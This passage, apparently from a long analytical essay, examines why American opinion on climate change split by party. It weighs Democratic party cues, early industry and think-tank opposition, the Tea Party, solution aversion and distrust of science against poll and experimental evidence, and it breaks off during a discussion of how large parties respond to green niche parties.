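The partisan gap widened on all four questions, mostly because Democrats changed their views. The four gaps grew by a total of 43 points, 32 of which came from Democrats. Strong Republicans moved away from the administration on two questions and slightly towards it on the other two. Their belief that warming had already been happening did not fall, and that was the closest of the four to a question about established fact.

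The only large change among Republicans, an 11-point fall in the share who expected future warming, is also within the margin of error. That margin is about 15 points, because only 81 strong Republicans took part in the first survey and 89 in the second. The 14-point rise among strong Democrats on past warming is slightly larger than its margin of about 11 points. None of the four gaps grew by more than chance could explain. The fact that all four grew is some evidence of a real change, but it would be stronger evidence if different people had answered each question.

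Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*, a shorter account by the same researchers, divides the strong partisans by how much they said they knew about global warming. The gap on past warming grew from 1 point to 20 among those who said they knew little or nothing, and from 9 to 11 among those who said they knew more. The gap also grew much more in the first group on the other three questions.

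The inference route predicts this, since people who know little have the most use for a shortcut. But the groups were tiny. There were only 81 strong Republicans, so when they were split in two, at least one group had 40 people or fewer. Some of the other results look like noise. For example, the gap on foreign aid shrank by 20 points among people who said they knew more, and nobody has explained why.

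Krosnick and colleagues thought Republican opinion shifted because people took cues from leaders they trusted, not because of a backlash. Clinton and Gore championed the issue while many prominent Republicans and conservatives expressed scepticism, and business groups paid for advertisements. The episode is therefore decent evidence that a campaign led by one party can divide the public, but weak evidence that it repels the other party's voters.

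### What Republicans heard from each party

Statements by Democrats are a more plausible cause of Republican voters' scepticism if those voters had few clear cues from their own party. Merkley and Stecula's earlier article, *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), analysed decades of climate coverage. It found that Democrats steadily supported action, while messages from Republicans were fewer and mixed until about 2009, when they became more clearly hostile. Merkley and Stecula also describe this pattern for the years around Gore's film.

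Gallup's polls suggest that most of the decline in Republicans' belief in warming came after the period of mixed messages. The share of Republicans who said that warming had already begun fell by about 1 point a year between 2001 and 2008, and by 6.5 points a year over the next two years. The slow decline fits the theory that Republicans were reacting to Democrats, because they had little else to react to in the news. The steep decline came when Republican politicians became nearly united in speaking against climate action.

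Statements by Democrats could still have contributed to the steep decline. Obama had just taken office and Democrats were trying to pass cap-and-trade, so Republicans were hearing more from them too. The deep recession may also have contributed. But anyone who thinks statements by Democrats were the main cause needs to explain why Republican belief fell so much faster once Republican politicians had taken a clear position.

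George Marshall, a veteran environmentalist who founded the charity Climate Outreach, disputes the idea that messages of denial were too rare to matter. The two political scientists found that "denialists" appeared in no more than 25% of news articles on climate change between 1984 and 2014. Marshall thinks 25% is a lot. In his reply to them in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, he asks what would happen to public opinion if neo-Nazis got that much of the coverage of Holocaust Memorial Day.

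The 25% is a maximum, however, and the 1997 counts suggest that the usual figure was often lower. But Marshall is right that a count of articles treats every message as equally persuasive. Scientists tend to be dry and to hedge, while a professional sceptic can tell a confident story. This is a reason to distrust the counts, but Marshall doesn't measure how much more persuasive the sceptics were, so we can't tell from his argument how much the counts missed.

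### Party cues and opinion over time

Merkley and Stecula tested for the backlash directly in *Party Cues in the News*. They combined 172 poll questions about climate change into an index of scepticism, which they could calculate separately for Republicans. Pollsters ask different questions at different times, so the index uses the questions that recur to estimate how opinion moved overall. The quarterly version covers 2001 to 2014, and the annual version goes back to 1986.

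They then used a computer to classify climate articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, to measure how often the coverage showed Democrats supporting climate science or action, and how often it showed Republicans opposing them. They also measured other things in the news that might have influenced opinion.

Part of the analysis relied on Granger causality, a test named after the economist Clive Granger. The test asks whether past values of one series help to predict another, beyond what the second series' own past already predicts. In its simplest form, with one earlier quarter, the equation is:

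scepticism this quarter = a + b × (scepticism last quarter) + c × (Democratic cues last quarter) + error

If *c* is reliably different from zero, Democratic cues "Granger-cause" scepticism. Researchers usually also test whether scepticism predicts cues, which matters here because politicians read polls and may adjust what they say in response.

The test shows less than its name suggests. Suppose Democrats promote a climate bill in the spring, energy companies advertise against it in the summer, and Republicans become more sceptical in the autumn. Democratic cues would predict the scepticism even if the advertisements had caused all of it. The test establishes which series moved first, so it can count against some explanations, but it can't exclude an unmeasured cause that arrives in between.

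A 10-point rise in Democratic cues was associated with an increase of 0.3 standard deviations in scepticism among Republicans, compared with 0.4 for a 10-point rise in hostile Republican cues. These are standard deviations of an index of the whole party's opinion, so they measure how much that opinion usually varied from one quarter to another, not how much individual Republicans differed.

Merkley and Stecula emphasise Democratic cues, writing in their abstract that cues "especially from Democrats" were associated with changes in scepticism. But a one-point increase in Republican cues was associated with at least as large a change, although the two estimates, 0.3 and 0.4, are probably too close to rank. Democratic cues could still have had the larger total effect, because they were more common in the news for most of the period.

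If the relationship is linear, a 20-point rise in Democratic cues would raise Republican scepticism by 0.6 standard deviations. Assuming that the index follows a normal distribution, a quarter that much above the average would be more sceptical than about 73% of quarters.

This can be converted very roughly into poll results. In Gallup's polls from 2001, 2006, 2007, 2008 and 2010, the share of Republicans who said warming had begun had a standard deviation of about 7 or 8 points. If the index moved in a similar way, a 20-point rise in Democratic cues would lower that share by around 4 or 5 points. The share actually fell by 20 points from 2001 to 2010. On these numbers, statements by Democrats contributed to the fall but were not its main cause.

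The calculation is fragile, and I would not want anyone to plan a campaign around it.

It assumes that the second 10 points have as much effect as the first, but a Republican who already knows where Democrats stand learns little from hearing it again. It also assumes that Republican politicians stay quiet while Democrats speak up, which Republicans rarely did. Doubling an uncertain estimate also doubles the uncertainty.

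The estimate was uncertain to begin with. The quarterly analysis has 54 or 55 observations, few for separating several influences that tended to rise and fall together. It begins in 2001, when Gallup's partisan gaps already averaged 16 points, so it can help explain why Republicans became more sceptical after that, but not why the divide began. The annual series goes back to the years before the parties divided, but it has only 29 observations.

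### The news that Republicans actually followed

Few Republicans read the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post*. The usual defence of relying on such papers is that other newsrooms follow them, so a cue that appears there will probably reach television and local papers too. A study of 11 newspapers from around the country by Sedona Chinn and colleagues, described in the University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax*, gives this some support. It found that coverage of politicians' views on climate had increased and that the two sides' messages had grown further apart, so the pattern is not limited to two papers.

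The amount of coverage may be less similar across outlets. Clark reports in *Study Reveals Increasing Polarization in Climate Change Coverage* that climate coverage rose by 299% in leading national newspapers between 2011 and 2022, and much more slowly in smaller outlets in the American heartland. Most of that period falls after Merkley and Stecula's data end. But if the difference already existed before then, a surge of Democratic cues in the *Times* would have been much smaller in the news that many Republicans saw.

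Talk radio is a bigger omission. One professional opponent of climate action told Marshall that while environmentalists wrote reports nobody would read, "We were all across conservative talk radio. Day and night." If radio hosts attacked climate science whenever Democrats raised it, an analysis without radio would attribute the hosts' influence to the Democrats.

Merkley and Stecula could reply that the hosts were responding to Democrats. That may be true, but then Republican voters were following hosts they trusted rather than reacting against Democrats.

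Brulle and colleagues found that public concern about climate change rose when Democrats in Congress spoke about it. There could still have been a backlash among Republicans, since average concern can rise while Republicans' concern falls. In 1997, for example, Democrats' views shifted more than Republicans' did. A Democratic politician who cared mainly about average concern would then have been right to keep talking, even if it made a bipartisan law harder to pass.

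### What happens when researchers control the cue

An experiment can avoid most of these problems, because the researcher decides who sees which message. Merkley and Stecula ran one in 2019 with 2,970 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some participants saw a cue from Democrats in favour of climate action, some saw one from Republicans against it, some saw both, and some saw a cue in which the parties agreed.

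| Cue | Change in strong Republicans' scepticism, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Democrats in favour | +0.06 |
| Republicans against | +0.06 |
| Both of these | +0.09 |
| Both parties in favour | No polarising effect |

An effect of 0.06 is small but not trivial. It is equivalent to about one in four strong Republicans moving one step towards doubt on a five-step scale. This result is the best evidence that a Democrat's endorsement can by itself make some Republicans more sceptical, because no radio host or Republican senator was there to reply.

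The two cues together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, which was 0.12. So if a Democrat withdrew from an argument in which Republicans were already attacking the science, strong Republicans' scepticism would rise by 0.06 instead of 0.09, a third less. Democrats' silence would make more difference if Republican politicians spoke about climate only after Democrats raised it, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they did.

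The bipartisan result favours the inference explanation over the dislike explanation. Participants who saw the parties agree knew where Republicans stood and didn't have to guess from what Democrats said. If they had mainly disliked agreeing with Democrats, some of that reaction should have remained. However, it could have been hidden if the Republican endorsement attracted people about as much as the Democratic one repelled them. The clear effects among strong Republicans are some evidence for dislike.

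The experiment's timing limits what it can show about history. By 2019 Americans had been dividing over climate for two decades, and practically every strong Republican knew what Democrats thought. The effect might have been smaller than it would have been in 1997, because the cue gave participants little new information. Or it might have been larger, because the parties' supporters disliked each other more by then and had learned to treat the subject as a test of loyalty. Nobody can run the experiment on the Republicans of 1997 to find out. The participants were also people who do paid tasks online, who differ from other Americans, and the strong Republicans among them may not be typical.

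Other experiments also found that party endorsements matter, but their results differ on which ones. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Stephen Nicholson told people during the 2008 presidential campaign that Barack Obama or John McCain supported a policy. An endorsement by their own party's candidate did not make people more supportive of the policy, but one by the other party's candidate made them less supportive. George W. Bush's endorsement likewise lowered support among Democrats without raising it among Republicans. Naming a party had less of this effect than naming a politician, which might help explain why Gore was so useful to opponents of climate policy. But Nicholson tested opinions about policies, and none of the policies concerned climate.

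In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen had earlier found strong effects from cues given by a person's own party. Students in his experiments judged welfare proposals largely by which party supported them, and once they knew that, the content made little difference. Most did not think the party's position had influenced them. Nicholson's results therefore do not show that out-group cues are generally stronger than in-group cues.

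*Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship* (2018), by Phillip Ehret, Leaf Van Boven and David Sherman, concerns a carbon tax that Washington State put to its voters in 2016. The state would have used the money to cut other taxes, which might have appealed to conservatives but was one reason some environmental groups opposed the measure. The researchers found that people's support depended on which party they believed was behind the policy. This is good evidence that party cues influence opinion in general. But people may favour a policy more when their own party backs it without being put off when the other party does. Only a comparison with a version that no party endorses can distinguish these effects.

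Toby Bolsen and James Druckman (2018) studied belief in the science instead of support for a policy. Telling people that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change made members of both parties more likely to think that scientists agree, but it did not make Republicans who knew a lot about politics more likely to believe in human-caused climate change themselves. When the researchers added a statement that politics had influenced the science, the message about agreement lost its effect. This happened without any Democrat endorsing anything, which suggests that a general impression that climate science is political may explain some of the effect that Merkley and Stecula attribute to statements by Democrats. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, also traces much of conservatives' doubt to elite rhetoric.

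Party cues in experiments are usually short, clear and hard to miss, unlike most political news. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) tested cues as they appear in real news coverage and found that most people barely changed their policy views. If the same is true of beliefs about climate, a single news story would have a smaller effect than the 0.06 found in the 2019 experiment. Small effects could add up over hundreds of stories or fade within days, and an experiment that measures opinion once, straight after the cue, can't show which happens.

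### Cues that don't come from politicians

Although Marshall criticises Merkley and Stecula, he agrees with them that environmentalists failed to engage people across the political spectrum. In his view, the movement presented climate change inside "a confused narrative of ecological collapse, social justice, and self-abnegation" that was bound to please its own supporters and funders. He thinks environmentalists did not set out to alienate anyone, but had little interest in what other people cared about. He fears that the movement still makes this mistake by expecting anyone who joins it on climate to agree with every other progressive cause.

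This describes left-coding, which doesn't require a politician. A conservative could hear a speech by a campaigner who never mentions the Democrats and still conclude that climate change is a concern for other people. Counting Democratic politicians in the news would not capture that reaction. If Marshall is right, the studies of party cues may have underestimated how much the left's way of talking about climate put conservatives off, even if they overestimated the influence of Democratic politicians.

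But his evidence is personal experience, and the causes are as hard to separate here as they are in the news. He says politicians and the media both shape public opinion and respond to it. Environmentalists may have spoken mainly to the left partly because conservatives had already stopped listening.

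## Did conservative opposition have other and earlier causes?

Voters may see climate change as a Democratic issue because Republicans abandoned it, in which case that view would be a result of Republican opposition rather than its cause. Republicans may have dropped the issue first because acting would hurt industries that support them or require more regulation than they could accept. Voters would then have come to link it with the only large party still promising to act.

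Dates help to separate the two accounts. If the left adopted the issue first, there should have been little organised opposition until Democrats had visibly taken it up. If opposition came first, it should have appeared while neither party was identified with the issue, and the Democrats' lead on it should have grown as Republicans abandoned it.

### The opposition of 1989

In 1989, three years before Gore's *Earth in the Balance* came out, the National Association of Manufacturers, a large business lobby, started the Global Climate Coalition. Its founding members came from the coal, electricity, oil and gas, car and rail industries, according to The Intercept (2022). The US president at the time was George H. W. Bush, a Republican who had promised to confront the greenhouse effect. The companies had a practical reason to organise. Grist, an environmental magazine, points out in its history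 of the coalition that governments had recently ordered chemical companies to phase out substances that damage the ozone layer. Limits on carbon dioxide would affect far more businesses.

The coalition disputed climate science, commissioned studies of what emissions limits would cost, tried to change how the public understood the issue, and lobbied politicians (Brulle 2022, *Advocating inaction*). Its aim throughout was to keep any cuts in emissions voluntary. A 1994 communications plan advised industry spokespeople to play down the findings of the UN's climate panel.

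The George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank, also published a report in 1989. It suggested that changes in the sun could explain much of the warming so far and that the greenhouse effect would add little. The senior physicists who wrote it briefed officials in the Bush White House. The institute had begun a few years earlier by defending "Star Wars", Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Two of the physicists, Frederick Seitz and Robert Jastrow, also publicly disputed the seriousness of ozone depletion.

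These people may have been reacting to environmentalism, but they were not reacting to a Democratic climate policy, because there wasn't one. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway think that members of this group saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. If so, they associated environmental regulation with the left before most Americans had heard of global warming, but with a movement and a style of government rather than a party.

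### The think tanks before Kyoto

Most conservative think tanks took up climate change later. McCright and Dunlap (2000), in *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, collected 224 publications on global warming that 14 of them had produced or circulated between 1990 and 1997. Only 27 came from 1990 to 1995, while 31 came from 1996 and 166 from 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference. The early publications were mostly books and long policy studies, but nearly half of those from the last two years were press releases and opinion articles.

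The increase was probably smaller than it appears. The researchers gathered the documents from the think tanks' websites in early 1998, when many organisations had posted little of their older work. The count also leaves out the Marshall Institute's 1989 report, which came before the period studied. Even so, 166 publications in one year is a lot.

McCright and Dunlap also coded what each publication argued. Many made several claims at once.

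| Claim | Share of publications |
|---|---|
| The evidence for global warming is weak or wrong | 71% |
| Policies against it would do more harm than good | 62% |
| It is a myth or scare tactic of environmentalists and bureaucrats | 18% |
| It is a political tool of the Clinton administration | 14% |

The think tanks rarely gave opposition to the left as their reason. Most of them argued about evidence and cost, and 58% of the publications warned of damage to the American economy. This is only modest evidence about their motives, because writers who want to persuade the public have good reason not to dwell on which party they dislike. The timing doesn't settle the question either, because Kyoto was both the first serious prospect of binding limits on American emissions and a project of Clinton and Gore.

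McCright and Dunlap themselves favour the first explanation. In *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003) they argue that earlier pollution laws had been compatible with industrial growth, despite businesses' complaints, whereas a treaty on carbon dioxide threatened growth, free markets, national sovereignty and deregulation. Conservatives cared about all four long before people associated climate change with Democrats.

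The think tanks gained a better audience in Congress when Republicans won control of it in 1994. McCright and Dunlap examined 287 testimonies at 37 congressional hearings on global warming. The share given by industry representatives, think-tank fellows and five prominent sceptical scientists rose from less than 10% in 1993 to 54% in 1997. The share given by natural scientists who were not in these groups, government or environmental organisations fell from 48% in 1992 to 4% (one of 26 witnesses) in 1997.

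After 1994 the five sceptics testified about as often as all of those other scientists combined. This was mainly because committees heard from far fewer mainstream scientists, a decline that had started before the Republicans took over. The sceptics had testified seven times in the five years up to 1994, and they testified six times in the next three.

The new Republican majority challenged other environmental science as well as climate science. In 1995 a House subcommittee held hearings on whether scientists had distorted the evidence on ozone, global warming and dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Two Republicans introduced bills to repeal the accelerated phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When a Democrat asked one of them, John Doolittle of California, which peer-reviewed work he had relied on, he said he would not get involved in "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents".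 The Senate had approved the ozone treaty unanimously under Reagan. The view of climate change as a Democratic issue can't explain why House Republicans now doubted the science behind that treaty, although a similar view of the environment as a whole might be part of the reason.

Organised opposition came early, but it had not yet visibly divided the public. In 1997, eight years after the coalition began, Republicans were still as likely as Democrats to say that warming had started. Organised opposition therefore explains the behaviour of some politicians in the 1990s much better than the beliefs of voters. It may have influenced voters later, by supplying arguments to politicians and broadcasters they trusted.

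### The Republicans who still backed action

In the 2000 election, George W. Bush ran against Gore, the person most closely associated with climate change. Bush still promised to seek a law to reduce power plant pollution, including the country's first legal limits on carbon dioxide. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, calls this a bold promise for a former oilman from a conservative, oil-dependent state. Bush opposed the Kyoto treaty, and he may have hoped to win over moderates rather than please his own party. But if Gore's involvement had already turned Republicans against the issue, Bush would have been among the first to notice.

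Bush dropped the promise less than two months after taking office, saying that limits would cost too much. Opponents had lobbied hard against it, including Haley Barbour, a former Republican Party chairman who represented electricity companies. He wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that the question was whether environmental policy would still prevail over energy policy, as it had under Clinton and Gore.

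Barbour evidently thought the comparison would help, so his memo is one of the few direct signs of Republican leaders using climate change's association with Democrats to argue against action on it. But his clients would have wanted the same decision no matter who the previous president had been.

Republican strategists also worried that Democrats owned the issue, but they did not recommend open hostility. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* notes that by 2002 consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate action without offending voters. The best-known advice came from the pollster Frank Luntz, who warned that the environment was probably the issue on which the party was most vulnerable. He told candidates to keep stressing that the science was uncertain.

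This suggests that issue ownership could produce doubt about the science without any backlash. When voters want a clean environment and trust the other party to provide it, it is safer for a politician to say that nobody yet knows whether there is a problem than to say that the goal isn't worth the money. If Luntz's clients reasoned this way, the Democrats' good reputation on the environment gave Republicans an incentive to dispute the facts instead of the goal. That would help explain why a disagreement about policy turned into one about science, which Egan's theory of issue ownership leaves unexplained. However, the evidence for this is a strategy memo, and the think tanks had already been disputing the science for years when it was written.

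Other Republicans kept supporting action. In 2003 Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, proposed a cap-and-trade bill. The Senate rejected it 55 to 43, with six of the 51 Republicans voting for it and ten Democrats voting against it. McCain won the Republican presidential nomination in 2008 while promising a cap-and-trade system.

That April Newt Gingrich, who had led the House Republicans to victory in 1994, appeared with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, in a television advertisement and said that the country must act on climate change. An organisation founded by Gore paid for the advertisement. When Gingrich sought the presidential nomination in 2011, he called it the dumbest thing he had done in years.

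These men were to some extent exceptions, which gives some support to the view that early left-wing ownership of the issue turned conservatives away. Bush reversed himself, and 45 Republican senators voted against McCain's bill. But McCain won the 2008 nomination, after Democrats had been the party of Kyoto for a decade. Republican primary voters early that year either didn't know that he had sponsored a climate bill or didn't think it disqualified him.

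Defenders of the theory could also argue that climate change's association with the left didn't turn conservatives against it until something triggered that effect. The obvious candidates are Obama's election and a Democratic majority large enough to pass a climate bill, but either would have alarmed opponents of regulation whether or not voters saw climate change as an issue of the left.

The same years are also a problem for the reverse account, in which Democrats came to own the issue because Republicans abandoned it. Democrats already led Republicans by 28 points on the environment in the summer of 2006, two years before Republicans nominated the sponsor of a climate bill for president. Their lead on climate in 2026 was 29 points. If the reverse account were right, the lead should have been much smaller in 2006. However, the two figures come from different questions, and most Republicans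 in Congress had been voting against environmental bills since well before 2006, so voters may already have decided that the party had abandoned the issue. Democratic ownership and Republican abandonment more likely developed together, since environmental groups allied themselves with Democrats while business pulled Republicans the other way, as Karol describes.

### What changed in 2009

The Tea Party, a protest movement against taxes and government spending, appeared in February 2009. Dunlap and colleagues say it joined an opposition that was already active, and that its groups ran "astroturf" campaigns, made to look like grass-roots ones, against climate legislation. Conservative donors, led by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, funded groups such as Americans for Prosperity, which helped direct the protesters' anger at the climate bill then before Congress. People who identified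 with the movement were much more sceptical about climate change than other Republicans.

Mother Jones' *POLL* (2014) reports a similar finding for trust in scientists from a survey in New Hampshire. The parties differed more over climate change and whether to trust environmental scientists than over abortion or the death penalty, and Tea Party supporters accounted for much of the difference.

Gallup's polls, however, do not support the idea that the Tea Party caused the fall in Republican belief. The table shows the percentage of each party who said the effects of warming had already begun.

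| March of | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2012 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 42% | 32% | 29% | 40% | 34% | 41% |
| Democrats | 76% | 68% | 70% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| Partisan gap | 34 | 36 | 41 | 25 | 41 | 34 |

Republicans lost 13 points between 2008 and 2010, ten of them by March 2009, when the Tea Party was a few weeks old and the House had not yet voted on the climate bill. Democrats lost eight points in the same year, so the partisan gap hardly changed. The financial crisis is the most likely reason people in both parties became less convinced. This early decline in both parties weakens any explanation of the steep fall that relies on party politics, including cues from Republican politicians.

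The parties diverged mostly in the second year, when Democrats recovered slightly and Republicans fell a little further. But by 2012, after the Tea Party had helped elect dozens of members of Congress, the gap between them was back to 25 points, the same as before Gore's film. It then widened to 41 again by 2015. Some of this movement is sampling noise, but the figures don't look like the result of a single event that permanently turned Republican voters against the science.

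The Tea Party's effect on Republican politicians is easier to believe. Incumbents had to fear a primary challenger from the right, and Gingrich's apology shows how far the acceptable position had moved in three years. In 2015–16, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, counted 182 members of Congress who denied or questioned human-caused warming. All were Republicans, and they made up about 60% of the Republicans in Congress. One of them was Jim Inhofe, who had co-sponsored the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990.

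### Following conservative leaders

If Republican voters take their views from their own politicians and media, their doubt about climate change should depend on how closely they follow politics. Tesler tested this by comparing climate change with evolution. Scientists agree about both, and many conservatives doubt both, so a general suspicion of science should produce a similar pattern for both.

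Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives, but it did not predict whether they rejected evolution. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, conservatives who paid attention to politics were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. An experiment in the same article suggested that Americans would be less sceptical about man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it, but that a similar shift in Congress on evolution would not change Americans' views of evolution.

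The comparison with evolution is a clever way to isolate the effect of political news, because doubts about evolution have a source outside politics, in religion. The comparison is less good at showing whose words in the news had the effect. A conservative who follows the news hears Democrats calling for action as well as Republicans dismissing it, so the same result could come from the backlash that Merkley and Stecula describe. The experiment is more informative on this point because it concerned what Republicans in Congress believe. It shows that their acceptance would reduce doubt, but this does not quite show that their rejection created it.

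Republican leaders still disagree about whether people are causing global warming, so voters who look to them for guidance can find support for either view. In a survey of American political elites published in *Environmental Research Communications* in 2026, Democrats agreed almost unanimously that the world is warming, that people are the main cause and that scientists widely accept this. Fewer than half of the Republicans affirmed human-caused warming, and nearly a third endorsed a conspiracy theory about climate.

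Politicians elsewhere are also more divided about climate change than the public. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* (Kotz, Giese and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 714 politicians and 18,281 citizens in eight countries, not including the United States. Respondents rated their belief in human-caused climate change from 1 to 7. The estimated ratings for people clearly on the right were 4.5 for politicians and 4.9 for citizens, compared with 6.2 and 5.5 for those clearly on the left.

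This could be because politicians led and voters followed at a distance, or simply because politicians have more consistent opinions than people who seldom think about politics. A single survey can't show which group moved first.

### Disliking the remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in a 2014 article of that name. A conservative who believes that government regulation is harmful and hears that global warming requires a great deal of it can avoid the conflict by deciding that the warming isn't real.

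In Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats all read the same scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century. Some also read about a proposed government remedy, such as a carbon tax or tighter regulation, while others read about a free-market remedy in which the United States would profit from green technology. The researchers then asked participants how much they thought temperatures would rise.

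| Proposed remedy | Republicans who expected at least the stated rise |
|---|---|
| Taxes or regulation | 22% |
| Free-market technology | 55% |

The remedy made no difference to Democrats. To check whether only conservatives play down a problem when they dislike the remedy, Campbell and Kay ran another experiment, this time on violent burglaries. Supporters of gun control were more inclined to play down how often such burglaries happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

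A 33-point difference is large for an experiment of this kind, but the experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. Even if half of the largest sample had been Republicans, each group would have had fewer than 50 of them, and the difference would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points. The true effect could therefore be much smaller. The experiment also measured what people said a few minutes after reading a text, so it can't show that dislike of a remedy keeps people doubtful for years.

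Solution aversion explains some of the history well. Republican voters had no particular reason to doubt global warming while it was a subject for scientists. Then, during the Kyoto campaign, they heard about it as a reason for a costly treaty, a few years after Congress had rejected Clinton's energy tax. Solution aversion explains current opinion less well, because many conservative Republicans who doubt the science still support regulating carbon dioxide. If they had rejected the science to avoid regulation, we would expect more of them to oppose it.

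The experiment also does not rule out the issue's association with the left as a cause of Republican opposition. The free-market text changed the remedy, but it also made concern about climate sound like something a businessman might share. Republicans may have responded to that rather than to the policy's expected cost. A better test would have a Democrat propose the market remedy and a Republican propose the tax.

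### Was it bound to happen?

The climate writer David Roberts argued in Grist in 2013 that conservative hostility was "more or less inevitable", no matter who spoke for the issue or how. He argued that American conservatives had spent decades developing an identity that included suspicion of scientific elites, hostility to government and loyalty to fossil fuels. He thought neither Gore nor Obama could have made such people accept climate science, and that it was wrong to blame either man for failing.

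Roberts relied on the work of Dan Kahan, a Yale researcher who studies how group loyalties affect people's beliefs. Kahan pointed out that Americans who are best at scientific reasoning are the most divided on climate, so ignorance can't be the main problem. He also thought most explanations had cause and effect the wrong way round. People look for claims that suit their group, and professional sceptics and partisan media make a living by supplying them. On this view, organised doubt is mostly a product of the divide, and so is the attention conservative media gave to Gore.

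Lobbying alone does not seem to explain conservative opposition. Guber found that worry about other environmental problems also divided by party between 1990 and 2010. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, likewise see the climate split as closely tied to a broader polarisation of American politics. As early as 1974, Riley Dunlap and a colleague predicted that business would not willingly bear the costs of environmental protection once the first enthusiasm faded.

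But it is too strong to call conservative opposition inevitable. Opposition to expensive climate policy was predictable in 1974, but widespread disbelief in the evidence was not. Egan and Mullin (2024) note in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* that Republicans and Democrats responded with similar interest and concern when climate first attracted political attention. The attentive conservatives who believed climate scientists in the 1990s did so despite already distrusting government and liking cheap petrol. Reagan's support for the ozone treaty also shows that a popular conservative president could accept environmental science and act on it. Climate change is a harder problem because whole economies depend on fossil fuels, but the ozone case makes it difficult to argue that conservative identity alone ruled out accepting the science.

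A more recent argument is that researchers have paid too much attention to doubt about climate and too little to distrust of science in general. In *From Doubt to Distrust*, the sociologist Dylan Bugden analysed a survey of 1,808 Democrats and Republicans with a method called Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition. It divides the gap between two groups into parts that go with measured differences between them. The part that goes with trust, for example, is:

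(Democrats' average trust − Republicans' average trust) × (change in climate attitude per point of trust)

Bugden found that lower trust in science accounted for more of the partisan gap in climate attitudes than denial of climate science did. For example, if Republicans scored one point lower on trust, and each point of trust went with a half-point difference in climate attitudes, trust would account for half a point of the gap. Bugden concluded that the distrust came from an anti-science conservative movement that is older and broader than the campaign against climate policy.

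The method shows how much of the gap is associated with trust, but not which came first. A Republican who has spent twenty years hearing that climate scientists are frauds will probably trust scientists less as a result. The survey was also not a random sample. Tesler's results are also a problem for the argument, since general distrust of science should affect beliefs about evolution too. But Tesler used older data, so doubt may have begun with cues about climate, and distrust may have since spread and now sustain that doubt.

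Some of the distrust of scientists among Republicans may have arrived with voters who joined the party. In the 1970s Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to have a great deal of confidence in the scientific community. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) used more than fifty years of data to study how this reversed. The main reason, according to a Harvard Kennedy School summary of the research, is that groups with lower trust in scientists moved towards the Republican Party. Rural people, religious people and people without degrees have trusted scientists less throughout the period. Their move could widen the partisan gap on climate even if no voter reacted to a Democrat or changed their mind.

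In a passage quoted in *The Strange New Politics of Science* (Issues in Science and Technology), Oreskes and Conway call conservative distrust of science "collateral damage" from distrust in government. On their account, conservatives turn against science when it gives government a reason to act. This is close to solution aversion, except that the distrust extends to a whole profession instead of a single finding.

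### Rivals and accomplices of ownership

Some of these causes leave less of the partisan gap to be explained by climate change being seen as an issue of the left. Companies that sold coal and oil would have fought limits on emissions even if Republicans had proposed them, and they organised to do so before Democrats had a climate policy. The left's association with the issue also didn't cause low-trust voters to move into the Republican Party, or belief in climate change to fall among supporters of both parties during the financial crisis.

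Cues from conservative politicians are harder to classify. A senator from a coal state who attacks climate science is defending local jobs, and would do so whichever party owned the issue. But Luntz's clients chose to question the science partly because voters trusted Democrats on the environment, and Barbour used Clinton and Gore as a warning. In those cases, Democratic ownership of the issue influenced conservative leaders, who then influenced voters. This indirect influence could matter even if ordinary Republicans never react to what a Democrat says.

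The left's ownership of the issue can also contribute to conservatives' dislike of the remedy. Any serious plan would have had to restrain the use of fossil fuels, but Democrats and environmental groups did most of the choosing between a treaty, a tax, a subsidy and nuclear power. Had conservatives developed the first well-known plan, Republicans might have associated the problem with a remedy they could accept. But this may not have changed much, since nearly nine in ten Republican senators rejected McCain's bill even though it relied on a market in permits.

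The left's association with climate change therefore explains least well how organised opposition began, which business interests and dislike of regulation are enough to explain. It better explains why Republicans who wanted to act found it so hard to continue. In the 2012 primaries, Gingrich could probably have defended a call for clean-energy research, but it was much harder to defend having made it beside Pelosi in an advertisement that Gore's organisation had paid for.

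## Do conservatives reject climate science wherever greens own the issue?

Americans have never elected a Green to Congress, yet they are more divided by party over climate change than Western Europeans, who have been electing greens to national parliaments since 1979. This counts against the idea that the left's ownership of the issue is enough to turn conservatives against climate science. If it were enough, conservatives should reject the science wherever voters firmly link the issue to a green or left party, and most of all where greens are strongest.

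### What large parties do when greens succeed

A conservative party doesn't have to take the opposite side on an issue just because a rival owns it. *Competition Between Unequals* (Meguid 2005) describes three ways a large party can respond when a small "niche" party campaigns on a new issue. Each response affects how much attention the issue gets and which party the voters link it to.

| Response | Salience of the issue | Ownership of the issue |
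|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Falls | Stays with the niche party |
| Adopt the niche party's position | Rises | May pass to the large party |
| Oppose the niche party's position | Rises | Becomes more firmly the niche party's |

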